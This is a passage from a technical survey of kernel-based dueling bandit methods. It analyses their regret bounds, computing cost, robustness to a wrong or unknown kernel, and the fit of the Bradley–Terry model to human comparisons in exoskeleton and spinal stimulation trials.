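The first term is sublinear if $\nu > 2d$, and the second only if $\nu > 3.5d$. In two dimensions the second condition is $\nu > 7$, which is even stricter than the condition in the POP-BO preprint. For $\nu = 2.5$ the leading exponent is 1.21, compared with the 0.79 that the appendix implies.

The definition of $D$ compares squared errors with $\epsilon^2$, but the proof compares them with $\epsilon$. This mismatch makes the problem worse, because under the definition $\lambda$ would shrink as $1/T^4$ and the bound on $D$ would grow as $T^{5a}$.

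Most of the loss is avoidable, because $\epsilon = 1/T^2$ is much smaller than the proof needs. Errors below $\epsilon$ add at most $\epsilon T$ to the total, so $\epsilon = 1/\sqrt{T}$ contributes only $\sqrt{T}$, and the paper's lemma for summing errors allows this value. With the definition's $\epsilon^2$, $\lambda$ is then proportional to $1/T$ and $D$ is at most $T^{2a}$. If the second term also contains $D$ instead of $D^2$, as a more careful summation allows, the bound becomes

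$$T^{1/2+2a} + \kappa\,T^{4a}.$$

Both terms are sublinear when $\nu > 3d/2$, the smoothness that Ben Yahmed and colleagues assume, but the leading exponent is larger than theirs by $a$. A coarser cover would lower this exponent further, as it does for POP-BO.

For the linear and squared exponential kernels, the appendix gives the correct growth rate in $T$. The shrinking regularisation multiplies the squared exponential information gain by a constant of about $3^{d+1}$, which is 27 in two dimensions. The appendix also drops the second term because powers of $\log T$ grow more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. But with $\gamma_T = \log^3 T$ and $\kappa = 1$, the second term falls below the first only after about $10^{20}$ comparisons.

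### How large a polylogarithm can be

Papers often omit $\log^{d+1}T$ from the bound as a polylogarithmic factor. At $T = 2{,}000$, it is about 440 in two dimensions but about $10^{29}$ in 32 dimensions, the size of the restaurant embeddings. The lower rate $\log^{d+1}T/(\log\log T)^d$ is still about $10^{19}$ in 32 dimensions.

The next table gives the number of comparisons after which each bound falls below $T$ for the squared exponential kernel, taking $\gamma_T = \log^{d+1}T$ and ignoring all other constants:

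| Dimension | MR-LPF | MaxMinLCB | POP-BO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93 | 24 million | $3\times10^{13}$ |
| 10 | $5\times10^{17}$ | $10^{44}$ | $10^{74}$ |
| 32 | $4\times10^{73}$ | $10^{171}$ | $10^{278}$ |

In high dimensions, a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors therefore gives no information about any search a person could complete.

Each answer adds only a limited amount of information, so $\gamma_T$ is never larger than $\frac{T}{2}\log(1+2/\lambda)$ for a kernel with non-negative values. For $T = 2{,}000$ and $\lambda = 1$ this limit is 1,099, far below the polylogarithm's value of $10^{29}$ in 32 dimensions. As long as the polylogarithm is far above the limit, it is not evidence that learning has slowed down. The information gain may still be growing almost in proportion to $T$, and if it is, none of the bounds is sublinear over that range.

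The omitted constants also make comparisons between kernels misleading. At $T = 10{,}000$ in two dimensions, MR-LPF's term is 2,800 for the squared exponential kernel and 370 for the Matérn kernel with $\nu = 2.5$, even though squared exponential functions are smoother and should be easier to learn. Without the constants, which depend on the lengthscale, the squared exponential term is smaller only for much larger $T$.

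### Finite sets and data with few effective dimensions

The kernel methods nevertheless worked on the restaurant data with 2,000 comparisons. One reason is that there are only 275 restaurants. The utilities of $n$ actions are $n$ numbers, and their differences have only $n-1$ degrees of freedom, whatever the dimension of the embeddings. For a kernel with non-negative values this gives

$$\gamma_T \le \frac{n-1}{2}\log\Big(1+\frac{2T}{(n-1)\lambda}\Big).$$

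For a fixed set of restaurants, the information gain therefore eventually grows only logarithmically, and the conditions on $\nu$ are no longer needed. This is true even if the kernel treats all restaurants as unrelated.

Similarity between the actions lowers the information gain further. Suppose the 275 restaurants form ten groups, and the kernel treats all restaurants within a group as identical. The differences then have nine degrees of freedom instead of 274. The effect on the bounds at $T = 2{,}000$, with $\lambda = 1$ and without constants, is large:

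| Basis for the bound on $\gamma_T$ | $\gamma_T$ at most | $\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$ | $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential rate, $d=32$ | $10^{29}$ | $10^{16}$ | $5\times10^{30}$ |
| Limit per answer | 1,099 | 1,480 | 49,100 |
| 275 unrelated restaurants | 376 | 870 | 16,800 |
| Ten groups of identical restaurants | 27 | 230 | 1,230 |

MaxMinLCB's term falls below $T$ only in the last row. If the restaurants were unrelated, the term would need about 1.7 million comparisons to fall below $T$. A finite set of restaurants therefore cannot by itself explain good results after 2,000 comparisons, and the similarity between restaurants must account for much of them.

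Real embeddings rarely form exact groups, but they may lie close to a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the surrounding space. If the surface has $q$ dimensions, the relevant functions are the RKHS functions restricted to it. For a Matérn kernel, this restriction lowers the Sobolev order from $\nu+d/2$ to $\nu+q/2$, which is the order of a Matérn RKHS in $q$ dimensions with the same $\nu$. The exponent $a$ is therefore $q/(2\nu+q)$. For a two-dimensional surface in 32 dimensions and $\nu = 2.5$, $a$ is 0.29 instead of 0.86. For the squared exponential kernel, $\log^{d+1}T$ becomes $\log^{q+1}T$. The learner does not need to know the surface, because the kernel matrix already reflects the distances between the actions.

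For a finite set, a designer can compute an upper bound on $\gamma_T$ without relying on growth rates. Information gain has diminishing returns, so choosing the most uncertain pair at every step achieves at least $1-1/e$, or 63%, of the maximum. MR-LPF uses this selection rule within a round. The rule does not depend on the answers, so the designer can run it on the actual embeddings before asking anyone a question. Adding up the information gained and dividing by 0.63 gives the bound for that set and kernel.

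### Computing cost

A finite set also makes the uncertainty cheap to compute. The learner can store an $n\times n$ matrix $C$ of posterior covariances between the utilities. The squared uncertainty of any pair is then

$$\sigma_t^2(x,x') = C(x,x) + C(x',x') - 2C(x,x').$$

For MaxMinLCB and MR-LPF, each new comparison changes $C$ by a rank-one matrix. The update takes about $n^2$ operations, or 76,000 for the restaurants, however many comparisons the learner has already made.

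GINOP weights each past comparison by the sigmoid's slope at the current estimate. All the weights change whenever the estimate does, so the learner has to recompute $C$ from scratch, which takes about $n^3$ operations, or 21 million. The weights are part of the reason $\kappa$ doesn't appear in the leading term.

MaxMinLCB and GINOP also fit a logistic regression after every comparison, and each Newton step in that fit takes about $n^3$ operations. MR-LPF fits only at the end of each round, or five times in 10,000 comparisons.

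POP-BO also has to solve a convex program for every candidate. Once the learner has shown all 275 restaurants, one choice requires on the order of $10^{11}$ operations, assuming 20 Newton steps per program.

POP-BO has an advantage on a continuous set because its reference action is fixed, so it searches only over single actions, not pairs. A grid with ten points per coordinate has 100 actions and 10,000 ordered pairs in two dimensions, and 100,000 actions and ten billion ordered pairs in five. Pásztor and colleagues point to approximate methods for two-level optimisation on large domains, but their regret bound assumes that the learner finds the exact leader and follower. MR-LPF has the best exponent, but its elimination step has to compare every surviving action with every other, which makes it one of the hardest algorithms to run on a full grid in more than a few dimensions.

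## When the kernel is wrong or unknown

Every regret bound so far assumes that the learner knows the kernel $k$ and a bound $B$ on the norm of $f$. In practice someone has to guess both. A guess that allows too many functions slows the search, while a guess that allows too few can make the confidence sets wrong.

### Too rough or too smooth

Suppose the true utility function has Matérn smoothness $\nu = 2.5$ in two dimensions and the learner assumes $\nu = 1.5$. Every function in the smoother space also belongs to the rougher one, so the guarantees still hold for a suitable $B$. But the learner has to rule out many spiky functions that it could have ignored with the correct $\nu$. The best possible regret exponent rises from 0.643 to 0.70. Ignoring constants, this raises the regret at $T = 10{,}000$ from about 370 to about 630.

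A kernel that is too smooth may exclude $f$ altogether. Take a diner with a price limit of €30. A restaurant at €29.50 has a utility of 3 and a similar one at €30.50 has a utility of 0, so the diner prefers the cheaper one 95% of the time. If price is the only coordinate and the lengthscale is €10, the two restaurants are a tenth of a lengthscale apart. The reproducing property then gives the smallest norm that permits such a drop, and the highest win probability that a function with norm 2 can assign to the cheaper restaurant:

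| Kernel | Smallest norm for a drop of 3 | Highest win probability if $B = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 30 | 0.55 |
| Matérn, $\nu = 2.5$ | 23 | 0.56 |
| Matérn, $\nu = 1.5$ | 18 | 0.58 |
| Matérn, $\nu = 0.5$ | 6.9 | 0.71 |

With $B = 2$, none of these kernels allows the true function, so no confidence set built from them can contain it, however many answers the learner collects. The fitted curve spreads the drop over prices on both sides of the limit. This lowers the estimates just below €30, where the best restaurant may be, so MR-LPF could eliminate that restaurant permanently.

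A milder mismatch can be harmless. *Regret-Based $(\epsilon,\delta)$-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tested a search that uses numerical readings on functions drawn with $\nu = 1.25$, while the learner assumed 1.5 or 2.5 and knew everything else about the kernel. With the paper's stopping rule, the search reached its target accuracy in all 200 runs. A competing rule failed on two or three of the 50 seeds in each setting. But functions drawn this way vary at about the same rate everywhere, so the test includes nothing like a price limit.

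### A bounded approximation error

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, study a learner that sees numerical readings of a function outside its norm ball. They assume that some function $\tilde{f}$ with norm at most $B$ stays within $\epsilon$ of $f$ at every action. Relative to $\tilde{f}$, each reading then has a bias of at most $\epsilon$. After $t$ readings, these biases can shift a kernel ridge prediction by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{t/\lambda}\,\sigma_t(x)$. Their algorithm EC-GP-UCB adds this amount to the usual confidence width. For a fixed $B$, its regret is of order

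$$\gamma_T\sqrt{T} + \epsilon T\sqrt{\gamma_T}.$$

The second term is linear in $T$, and Bogunovic and Krause prove that a loss of order $\epsilon T$ is unavoidable in general. For example, let $f$ be zero except for a spike of height $\epsilon$ at one unknown point of a continuous set. The zero function is within $\epsilon$ of $f$, and no learner can expect to find the spike, so the learner loses $\epsilon$ in every round. For $\epsilon = 0.05$, $T = 2{,}000$ and $\gamma_T = 10$, the total loss is 100, while the linear term in the bound is 316.

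EC-GP-UCB requires $\epsilon$ as an input, but Bogunovic and Krause's other algorithm, Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling, does not. It eliminates actions in rounds, much as MR-LPF does, and sets its confidence widths as if $\epsilon$ were zero. It may eliminate the best action, but the proof shows that a nearly optimal one always remains. Its regret bound matches EC-GP-UCB's up to logarithmic factors. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) lowers the bound to $\sqrt{\gamma_T T} + \epsilon T$ by splitting the domain and fitting a separate estimate in each region. The proof requires extra conditions on the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions within each region.

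These results help when the target function is steep, but not when it jumps. Functions in the RKHS of a continuous kernel are continuous, so if the target jumps by 3, every function in the RKHS is off by at least 1.5 on one side of the jump, and the guarantee becomes useless. If the target falls steeply but continuously, the designer can make $\epsilon$ smaller by accepting a larger $B$.

There seems to be no version of these theorems for kernel methods that learn from comparisons. Ben Yahmed and colleagues say the RKHS assumption may be too restrictive, but GINOP, like MR-LPF and SI-CDB, still needs a known class that contains $f$.

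Part of the argument carries over. If $\tilde{f}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $f$, utility differences are wrong by at most $2\epsilon$ and win probabilities by at most $\epsilon/2$. The answers therefore look like those of a person with utility $\tilde{f}$, with at most a fraction $\epsilon/2$ of them flipped, or about 50 out of 2,000 for $\epsilon = 0.05$. For linear utilities, some algorithms, such as RCDB-S, already tolerate flipped answers. For kernels, a rough calculation that adds this bias to MaxMinLCB's proof gives a linear term of order $\kappa\epsilon T\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, so the bound would guarantee nothing for $\kappa = 56.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$.

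### Unknown smoothness

Could the learner instead work out $\nu$ as it goes? Liu and Singh (2023), in *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits*, prove that this has a price. Their result concerns numerical readings and one-dimensional actions. A learner with low regret on every smooth function spends few rounds away from the apparent maximum, which is too few to find the narrow bumps that a rougher kernel permits. If its regret on the smoother class is at most $R$, then on some function in a rougher class with smoothness $\nu_1$ its regret is at least of order

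$$T\,R^{-\nu_1/(\nu_1+1)}.$$

For $\nu = 2.5$ and $\nu = 1.5$, the exponents of $T$ are:

| Learner | True $\nu = 2.5$ | True $\nu = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true $\nu$ | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| Always assumes 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Always assumes 2.5 | 0.583 | no guarantee |
| Adapts, and is optimal for 2.5 | 0.583 | 0.65 |

Liu and Singh show that CORRAL, an existing master algorithm, achieves the result in the last row. It runs several base algorithms, each with its own $\nu$ and $B$, and gives more rounds to those that earn more. The guarantee requires the true values of $\nu$ and $B$ to be among those it tries. Adapting causes only a small loss here, and only in cumulative regret. Liu and Singh note that a learner judged on its final recommendation can adapt to unknown smoothness without losing the optimal rate.

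The impossibility result should also hold for comparisons, because they separate candidate functions no better than noisy readings do, but nobody appears to have written this out. Giving GINOP the union of several kernels' norm balls would not avoid the problem. The union's eluder dimension and covering number are at least as large as those of the roughest kernel's ball, up to a constant factor for the covering number. The resulting bound would be no better than the one for assuming the roughest kernel from the start.

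### Unknown length scale and norm

Practitioners usually fit the lengthscale to the data by maximum likelihood. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) shows how this can fail on a function that is almost linear except for one bump, which contains the maximum. As long as the learner has sampled only the linear part, maximum likelihood gives a long lengthscale. The confidence band then becomes narrow and excludes the bump, so the learner never samples it.

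Their algorithm, A-GP-UCB, runs GP-UCB with assumptions that loosen over time. From initial guesses $\theta_0$ for the lengthscale and $B_0$ for the norm, it sets

$$\theta_t = \frac{\theta_0}{g(t)}, \qquad B_t = b(t)\,g(t)^d B_0,$$

where $g$ and $b$ are slowly growing functions such as $\log t$. The factor $g(t)^d$ is there because a function's norm can grow when the lengthscale shrinks. Sooner or later the norm ball contains $f$, and from then on the usual proof applies. Before that, each round can cost up to $2B$. With $g(t) = \log t$, a lengthscale guess that is three times too long takes about 20 rounds to correct, and one that is ten times too long takes about 22,000.

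A-GP-UCB never stops shrinking the lengthscale, so it keeps exploring long after it has reached the right value. For the squared exponential kernel, halving the lengthscale can multiply the information gain by $2^d$. Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024), in *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters*, keep the longer lengthscales in play instead. Their algorithm, LB-GP-UCB, works as follows:

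1. Each candidate lengthscale comes with the regret bound that would hold if it were right. In each round, the learner uses the candidate whose bound, for the rounds it has had so far, is smallest.
2. It drops a candidate whose average reading is worse than another's by more than the bounds allow.
3. From time to time it adds a shorter lengthscale to the list.

A-GP-UCB's bound is larger than that of GP-UCB with the best lengthscale by a factor of order $g(T)^d$, while LB-GP-UCB's is larger by a factor of order only $d\log g(T)$. In two dimensions with $g(T) = \sqrt{T}$ and $T = 10{,}000$, these factors are 10,000 and about 9. This comparison treats the error in the initial lengthscale $\theta_0$ as a constant, but its effect can be large. If $\theta_0$ is ten times too long, LB-GP-UCB's bound has another factor of about 460.

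Ziomek and colleagues tested LB-GP-UCB on two synthetic functions and two materials-design problems, one with four dimensions and one with five. On the materials problems, maximum likelihood and a fully Bayesian treatment of the lengthscale got stuck at poor designs, while LB-GP-UCB did well on both. An extension also handles an unknown norm. The method uses one lengthscale for all coordinates and assumes the noise level is known.

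### Why comparisons make this harder

No published counterpart of A-GP-UCB or LB-GP-UCB for comparisons seems to exist, and three obstacles stand in the way.

CORRAL and LB-GP-UCB evaluate each candidate by the rewards it obtains, but comparisons do not reveal rewards. Suppose one candidate has converged to a five-star restaurant and another to a three-star one, and each compares its restaurant with itself. The outcomes are coin flips in both cases, so they do not show that the first candidate is doing better. The master algorithm would have to compare the two restaurants with each other, which would require redoing the regret analysis.

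The norm bound $B$ also has a different role with comparisons than with numerical readings, where the size of the utilities and the size of the noise are separate. In the Bradley–Terry model the noise is fixed, so a person who chooses consistently has large utilities and one who chooses erratically has small ones. An unknown $B$ therefore resembles an unknown noise level, and Ziomek and colleagues know of no method that handles an unknown noise level together with an unknown lengthscale. Suppose a diner picks restaurant X over restaurant Y, and then picks a near-copy of Y over X. Either the diner is erratic, which fits a small $B$ with a long lengthscale, or the utility changes sharply between Y and its copy, which fits a large $B$ with a short lengthscale.

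The last obstacle is $\kappa$, which is about $e^{2B}$ in the proofs. If $B_t$ grows as $B_0\log t$, as A-GP-UCB allows, $\kappa$ grows as $t^{2B_0}$. For $B_0 = 1$ that is $t^2$, which makes every bound that contains $\kappa$ vacuous, even GINOP's, where $\kappa$ appears only in the second term. If $B_t$ grew as $B_0\log\log t$ instead, $\kappa$ would grow only as a power of $\log t$, but $B_t$ would take about 530 million comparisons to reach $3B_0$.

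Bounding the range of the utilities separately from the norm helps. Under the squared exponential kernel, the price limit needs a norm of 30, and the proofs would then use a $\kappa$ of about $10^{26}$. If the designer knows that utilities span at most four stars, $\kappa$ is at most 56.6 whatever the norm. Adding this bound to POP-BO's convex program requires only linear constraints on the utilities.

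### Doubling the norm bound

POP-BO doubles $B$ when the likelihood looks too low. Xu and colleagues give no threshold or proof for this rule and say only that it is based on hypothesis testing.

Taken literally, the rule can miss the error it is meant to catch. Suppose $B = 0.71$, which limits the utility difference between two dissimilar restaurants to 1 and the better one's win probability to 0.73. The diner picks the better one in 95 of 100 duels. The best fit within the norm ball has a log-likelihood of −36.3. If the fitted win probabilities were right, the expected log-likelihood would be −58.2, so the observed value looks high rather than low. This always happens when a person is more consistent than the model allows. The warning sign is that a larger $B$ fits much better, as it does here, where doubling $B$ raises the log-likelihood to −22.7.

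A larger norm ball never fits worse, so the rule needs a threshold for the improvement. The likelihood-ratio argument that tightens POP-BO's margin supplies one, because it still works if the competing function changes from round to round, as long as the learner fixes it before each answer. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the estimate with bound $2B$, fitted to the first $i-1$ answers, gives to answer $i$. The learner doubles $B$ when

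$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log q_i \;-\; \max_{\|g\|_k \le B} \ell_t(g) \;\ge\; \log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

If the true norm is at most $B$, the probability that this ever happens is at most $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$ the threshold is 3.0, and in the example the left side is about 13.

The test can still stall, because its left side stops changing if the learner settles on comparing a poor action with itself. Some duels between random pairs would prevent this, but only about $\sqrt{T}$ of them if regret is to stay sublinear. Doubling is also a coarse step when $\kappa$ is exponential in $B$. Going from $B = 2$ to 4 raises $\kappa$ from 56.6 to 2,983, while going to 2.5 raises it only to 150. Finally, a better fit with a larger $B$ does not show that $B$ was the problem. In the price example, the learner would have to double $B$ four times under the squared exponential kernel but only twice under the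 Matérn kernel with $\nu = 0.5$.

### Checks on real answers

A practitioner can test a kernel on held-out duels. The basic measure is the average log-likelihood per held-out answer, which is −0.693 for a model that gives each answer a probability of one half. If the favourite wins 73% of the time and the model predicts this, the average is −0.582, and about 64 held-out answers are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. Telling two reasonable kernels apart usually takes many more. All repetitions of a pair should go on the same side of the split, since otherwise the model can score well by memorizing pairs.

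A calibration check shows what kind of error the model makes. It groups the held-out duels by the favourite's predicted win probability and compares each group's prediction with the share of duels the favourite won. With 100 duels in a group, the standard error is about 0.04 near a prediction of 0.8. If favourites win more often than predicted in every group, $B$ is too small or the penalty $\lambda$ is too large. If they win less often, the model is overconfident. A kernel that is too smooth may pass the overall check and fail only in one region, so it helps to repeat the check on subsets, such as duels with one restaurant on each side of €30. Miscalibration can also mean that the answers do not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

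A linear model fitted to the same duels is a useful baseline. If it predicts held-out answers as well as the kernel does, the kernel's extra flexibility has brought no benefit so far, and the linear model needs fewer comparisons. If the linear model predicts better, the kernel's lengthscale is probably too short for the amount of data. When there are few actions and each has appeared many times, a model with a separate utility for each action is another useful baseline. If that model predicts better, the kernel is smoothing away real differences between actions.

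All of these checks depend on which duels the learner has run. A random split of a low-regret algorithm's data tests the model mainly on good actions. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' example, the fitted model would pass every check on the linear part of the function and still miss the bump that contains the maximum. To look for such a bump, the learner has to try actions far from those it has already tried, for instance by comparing a few of them with the action it currently ranks highest.

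## How well the assumptions fit human comparisons

Most experiments so far used simulated answers that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Trials with people are small, and many come from rehabilitation, where a person can often say which of two settings feels better but finds it hard to rate each one with a number.

### Trials in which people gave the answers

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) used their CoSpar algorithm to tune one or two features of the gait of Atalante, a powered exoskeleton that does the walking for its wearer. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) extended CoSpar to six features as LineCoSpar.

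Both build on *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2017), which evaluates its kernel method, KernelSelfSparring, only in simulation. The same group's spinal stimulation trial used a different algorithm, CorrDuel, which Sui, Yue and Burdick (2017) describe in *Correlational Dueling Bandits with Application to Clinical Treatment in Large Decision Spaces*.

| Algorithm | People | Comparisons | Similarity | Proved bound |
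|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSpar | 3 | up to 19 each | squared exponential | none |
| LineCoSpar | 6 | up to 29 each | squared exponential | none |
| KernelSelfSparring | none | simulated | squared exponential | only for unrelated actions |
| CorrDuel | 2 | 414 in total | correlation of electric fields | under conditions the trial did not meet |

In CoSpar's main experiment, three able-bodied volunteers each walked 20 times with step lengths from a list of 15. They compared each walk with the previous one and could also ask for longer or shorter steps. Afterwards, each volunteer walked with the step lengths of highest, average and lowest estimated utility and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three rankings matched the model's, which would happen by chance with probability 1 in 216. The three gaits were far apart in estimated utility, so the test shows that CoSpar can distinguish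 good gaits from bad ones, but not that it found the best.

LineCoSpar searches the six-dimensional space one line at a time. Each trial has three steps:

1. Draw a random line through the gait with the highest estimated utility.
2. Sample a utility function from the Gaussian process model, and pick the gait that maximises it among the points on the line and the gaits already tried.
3. Ask the person to compare this gait with the previous one and, if they wish, to suggest an improvement. A suggestion counts as a win for the suggested gait, which the person has not yet tried.

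After 30 trials, each of six able-bodied volunteers compared the recommended gait with four random ones. Four people preferred it all four times, one preferred it three times and one preferred it once. The recommended gait therefore won 20 of 24 comparisons, and coin flips would produce 20 or more wins less than once in a thousand tries.

Beating random gaits is easy, however. The win rate of 0.83 against them estimates the Borda function. If the volunteers never made mistakes, a gait better than 83% of all gaits would have the same win rate. The best of 30 random gaits would on average be better than 97% of all gaits, so the trial does not show that the kernel helped.

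The kernel may have helped little, because its lengthscale was 0.15 in every coordinate. If the coordinates run from 0 to 1, two gaits a typical distance apart have a similarity of about $10^{-10}$. Each answer would then have affected the estimates only for gaits very close to those the person had tried.

No regret bound covers CoSpar or LineCoSpar. For $K$ unrelated actions, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues prove that regret is eventually of order $K\log T/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two best actions. They only conjecture a similar guarantee for the kernel version. Lazzaro and colleagues later proved a bound for Thompson sampling when the learner draws both actions afresh, but LineCoSpar reuses the previous gait and adds suggestions.

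### Spinal stimulation

In the CorrDuel trial, two paralysed patients tried to stand while an implanted electrode array stimulated the spinal cord. Clinicians, not the patients, judged which of two stimulation patterns worked better. They first used medical knowledge to narrow about 43 million possible patterns to between 1,000 and 10,000.

CorrDuel picks two of the remaining patterns at random for a duel and counts the result partly toward similar patterns. Suppose a third pattern has a similarity of 0.8 to the winner and 0.5 to the loser, and the winner and loser have a similarity of 0.5 to each other. CorrDuel credits the third pattern with 0.87 of a duel and 0.66 of a win. It drops the worst pattern once that pattern's confidence interval lies below that of the best.

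Sui and colleagues could not measure regret because nobody knows the best pattern. They report that CorrDuel's final selection included every pattern that clinicians had chosen by hand, and good ones they had missed. The trial had no control group that used another search method.

The theorem for CorrDuel bounds the time until only nearly optimal patterns remain. It assumes that the shared results are unbiased and that any two patterns have a similarity of at least some $\mu > 0$. In the trial, some pairs had negative correlations, which CorrDuel ignores, so no such $\mu$ exists. Even with $\mu = 0.1$ and the proof's unspecified constant set to 1, removing every pattern that loses to the best more than 60% of the time would take about 12,000 comparisons.

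In a later clinical trial, E-STAND, patients gave the answers. *Optimization of Spinal Cord Stimulation Using Bayesian Preference Learning and Its Validation* (Zhao, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2021) reports results for five participants, and *Epidural stimulation restores muscle synergies by modulating neural drives* describes the procedure. Participants used one setting a day at home and compared it with the previous day's in an online survey each evening. They could also change the stimulation amplitude themselves, so the learner did not control everything that might affect their answers.

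### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Recent trials differ greatly in how many questions people answer. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025), people made 12 comparisons while walking on a treadmill, rested, and then did a second round to check the result. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) tested nine healthy adults with ankle or elbow devices. At each walking speed, the ankle study collected 100 comparisons and 101 judgments of whether a setting was acceptable.

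Several groups have extended the approach of Tucker and colleagues. Taddei, Koppen and colleagues (2026) adapted LineCoSpar to tune a four-parameter prosthesis controller and tested it in simulation and in real use. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a method that likewise learns only from the wearer's own comparisons, without first collecting data from other people.

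### Preference cycles

A diner may usually prefer restaurant A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need $f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A)$. A different kernel or increasing link function does not help.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the utility difference, so around any triangle they must add up to zero:

$$\big(f(A)-f(B)\big) + \big(f(B)-f(C)\big) + \big(f(C)-f(A)\big) = 0.$$

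If the diner holds each of the three preferences with probability 0.7, each log-odds is 0.85 and the three sum to 2.54. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three restaurants the same utility, so it predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair.

Single answers can form a cycle by chance. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, three duels form a cycle 13% of the time. But the Bradley–Terry model makes both directions of the cycle equally likely, because $s(1)\,s(1)\,s(-2) = s(-1)\,s(-1)\,s(2)$. For the cyclic diner, one direction appears 34% of the time and the other 3%. An experimenter can therefore test for cyclic preferences by repeating all three duels and counting the cycles in each direction.

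A strong cycle takes few duels to detect this way. If each item in the cycle beats the next with probability 0.7, the sum of the log-odds is two standard errors from zero after about nine duels per pair, compared with about 134 if the probability is 0.55.

The exoskeleton trials provide little evidence about cycles. If every gait in LineCoSpar's trial was new, the comparisons formed a chain, and some utility function would fit any set of answers. In the 2026 ankle and elbow study, participants whose comparison contradicted their ratings repeated the current rating and comparison until the conflict disappeared, so the final data are more consistent than the first responses.

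### Pooling people

Many datasets combine answers from different people. Even if each person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the pooled answers generally do not.

Suppose half the people assign utilities of 4, 2 and 0 to A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent. The pooled win probability is the average of the two groups' probabilities:

| Pair | First group | Second group | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
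|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| B against C | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| A against C | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 1.05 |

A single utility function would require log-odds of 1.60 for A against C, the sum of the log-odds for A against B and B against C. The pooled log-odds can't get that high because half the people are indifferent. This keeps the pooled probability of choosing A over C below 0.75, or log-odds of about 1.10, however strongly the other half prefers A.

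The error is small in this example. With equal numbers of duels per pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit spaces the utilities 0.63 apart and misses each pooled probability by about 0.04. It also ranks the restaurants correctly.

Pooling can do more damage when people disagree. Let three equal groups have these utilities:

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 2 |
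| Third | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 59% of the time, so the pooled preferences form a cycle even though no individual's preferences do.

Volunteers in the LineCoSpar trial disagreed in their preferences. Tucker and colleagues fitted a cost function, based on a simple physical model of walking, to five people's preferences and tested it on the sixth. For one volunteer, it predicted only 12.5% of the preferences correctly. A different cost function, which favours gaits that keep the body's weight over the feet, predicted all of that volunteer's preferences.

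A learner can avoid this problem by treating the person as part of the context and using a kernel to specify how similar people are. The learner then needs enough answers to learn how tastes differ.

### Ties, fatigue and memory

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for "no preference". CoSpar and LineCoSpar let people give this answer but discard it. The effect of discarding these answers depends on why people give them.

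Suppose a person names a preference only if the perceived difference exceeds 1. At a true utility difference of $u$, the better action wins with probability $s(u-1)$, the worse one wins with probability $s(-u-1)$, and they otherwise tie. Two equal actions then tie 46% of the time, compared with 4% for actions four stars apart.

After the learner discards ties, the log-odds are 1.43 at a difference of 1 and 2.74 at a difference of 2. The second is nearly twice the first, as the Bradley–Terry model requires, but both exaggerate the true differences. A larger problem is that a successful learner mostly compares good actions with each other, and these often tie, so it discards many of its later answers. It could instead include the probability of a tie in the likelihood, and the fitting problem would stay convex.

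A person may not know which option they prefer, which is different from being indifferent between them. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, list nine optimisation methods that learn from people. Only one models indifference, and none models a missing preference. After a study of six feedback interfaces with 360 people, they recommend asking people to rank several options and indicate how far apart the options are.

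Fatigue and memory limit the number of usable answers. Tucker and colleagues asked people to compare consecutive gaits because people had difficulty remembering more than two. The hip exoskeleton study used a pilot to set the number and timing of comparisons so that people would neither tire nor forget the options. These precautions do not measure how much fatigue changes the answers.

A person may also favour whichever gait they saw last, which adds a bias $b$ to the log-odds that they choose it. With $b = 0.5$, the later of two equal gaits wins 62% of the time. If every question compares a new gait with the previous one, this bias inflates the model's estimate of each new gait relative to the one before. Over a chain of 29 comparisons, the errors add up to 14.5 in favour of the last gait, although the kernel's penalty would remove much of this. The experimenter can estimate $b$ by repeating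 some pairs in the opposite order.

The theory also assumes that $f$ stays fixed. Tucker and colleagues expect preferences to change over time, and *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* raises the same concern about patients comparing stimulation settings. Changing preferences are especially harmful to MR-LPF because it never tries an action again after eliminating it.

### Kernels that allow cycles

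A more general model replaces the utility difference with any function $h$ on pairs that changes sign when the two actions swap places:

$$P(x \succ x') = s\big(h(x,x')\big), \qquad h(x,x') = -h(x',x).$$

A function with this property is skew-symmetric. A kernel $k$ on actions gives a suitable kernel on pairs,

$$k_S\big((x,x'),(y,y')\big) = k(x,y)\,k(x',y') - k(x,y')\,k(x',y).$$

If A, B and C are unrelated under $k$, the kernel value between any two of the three duels is zero. The model can then fit any three win probabilities, including ones that form a cycle.

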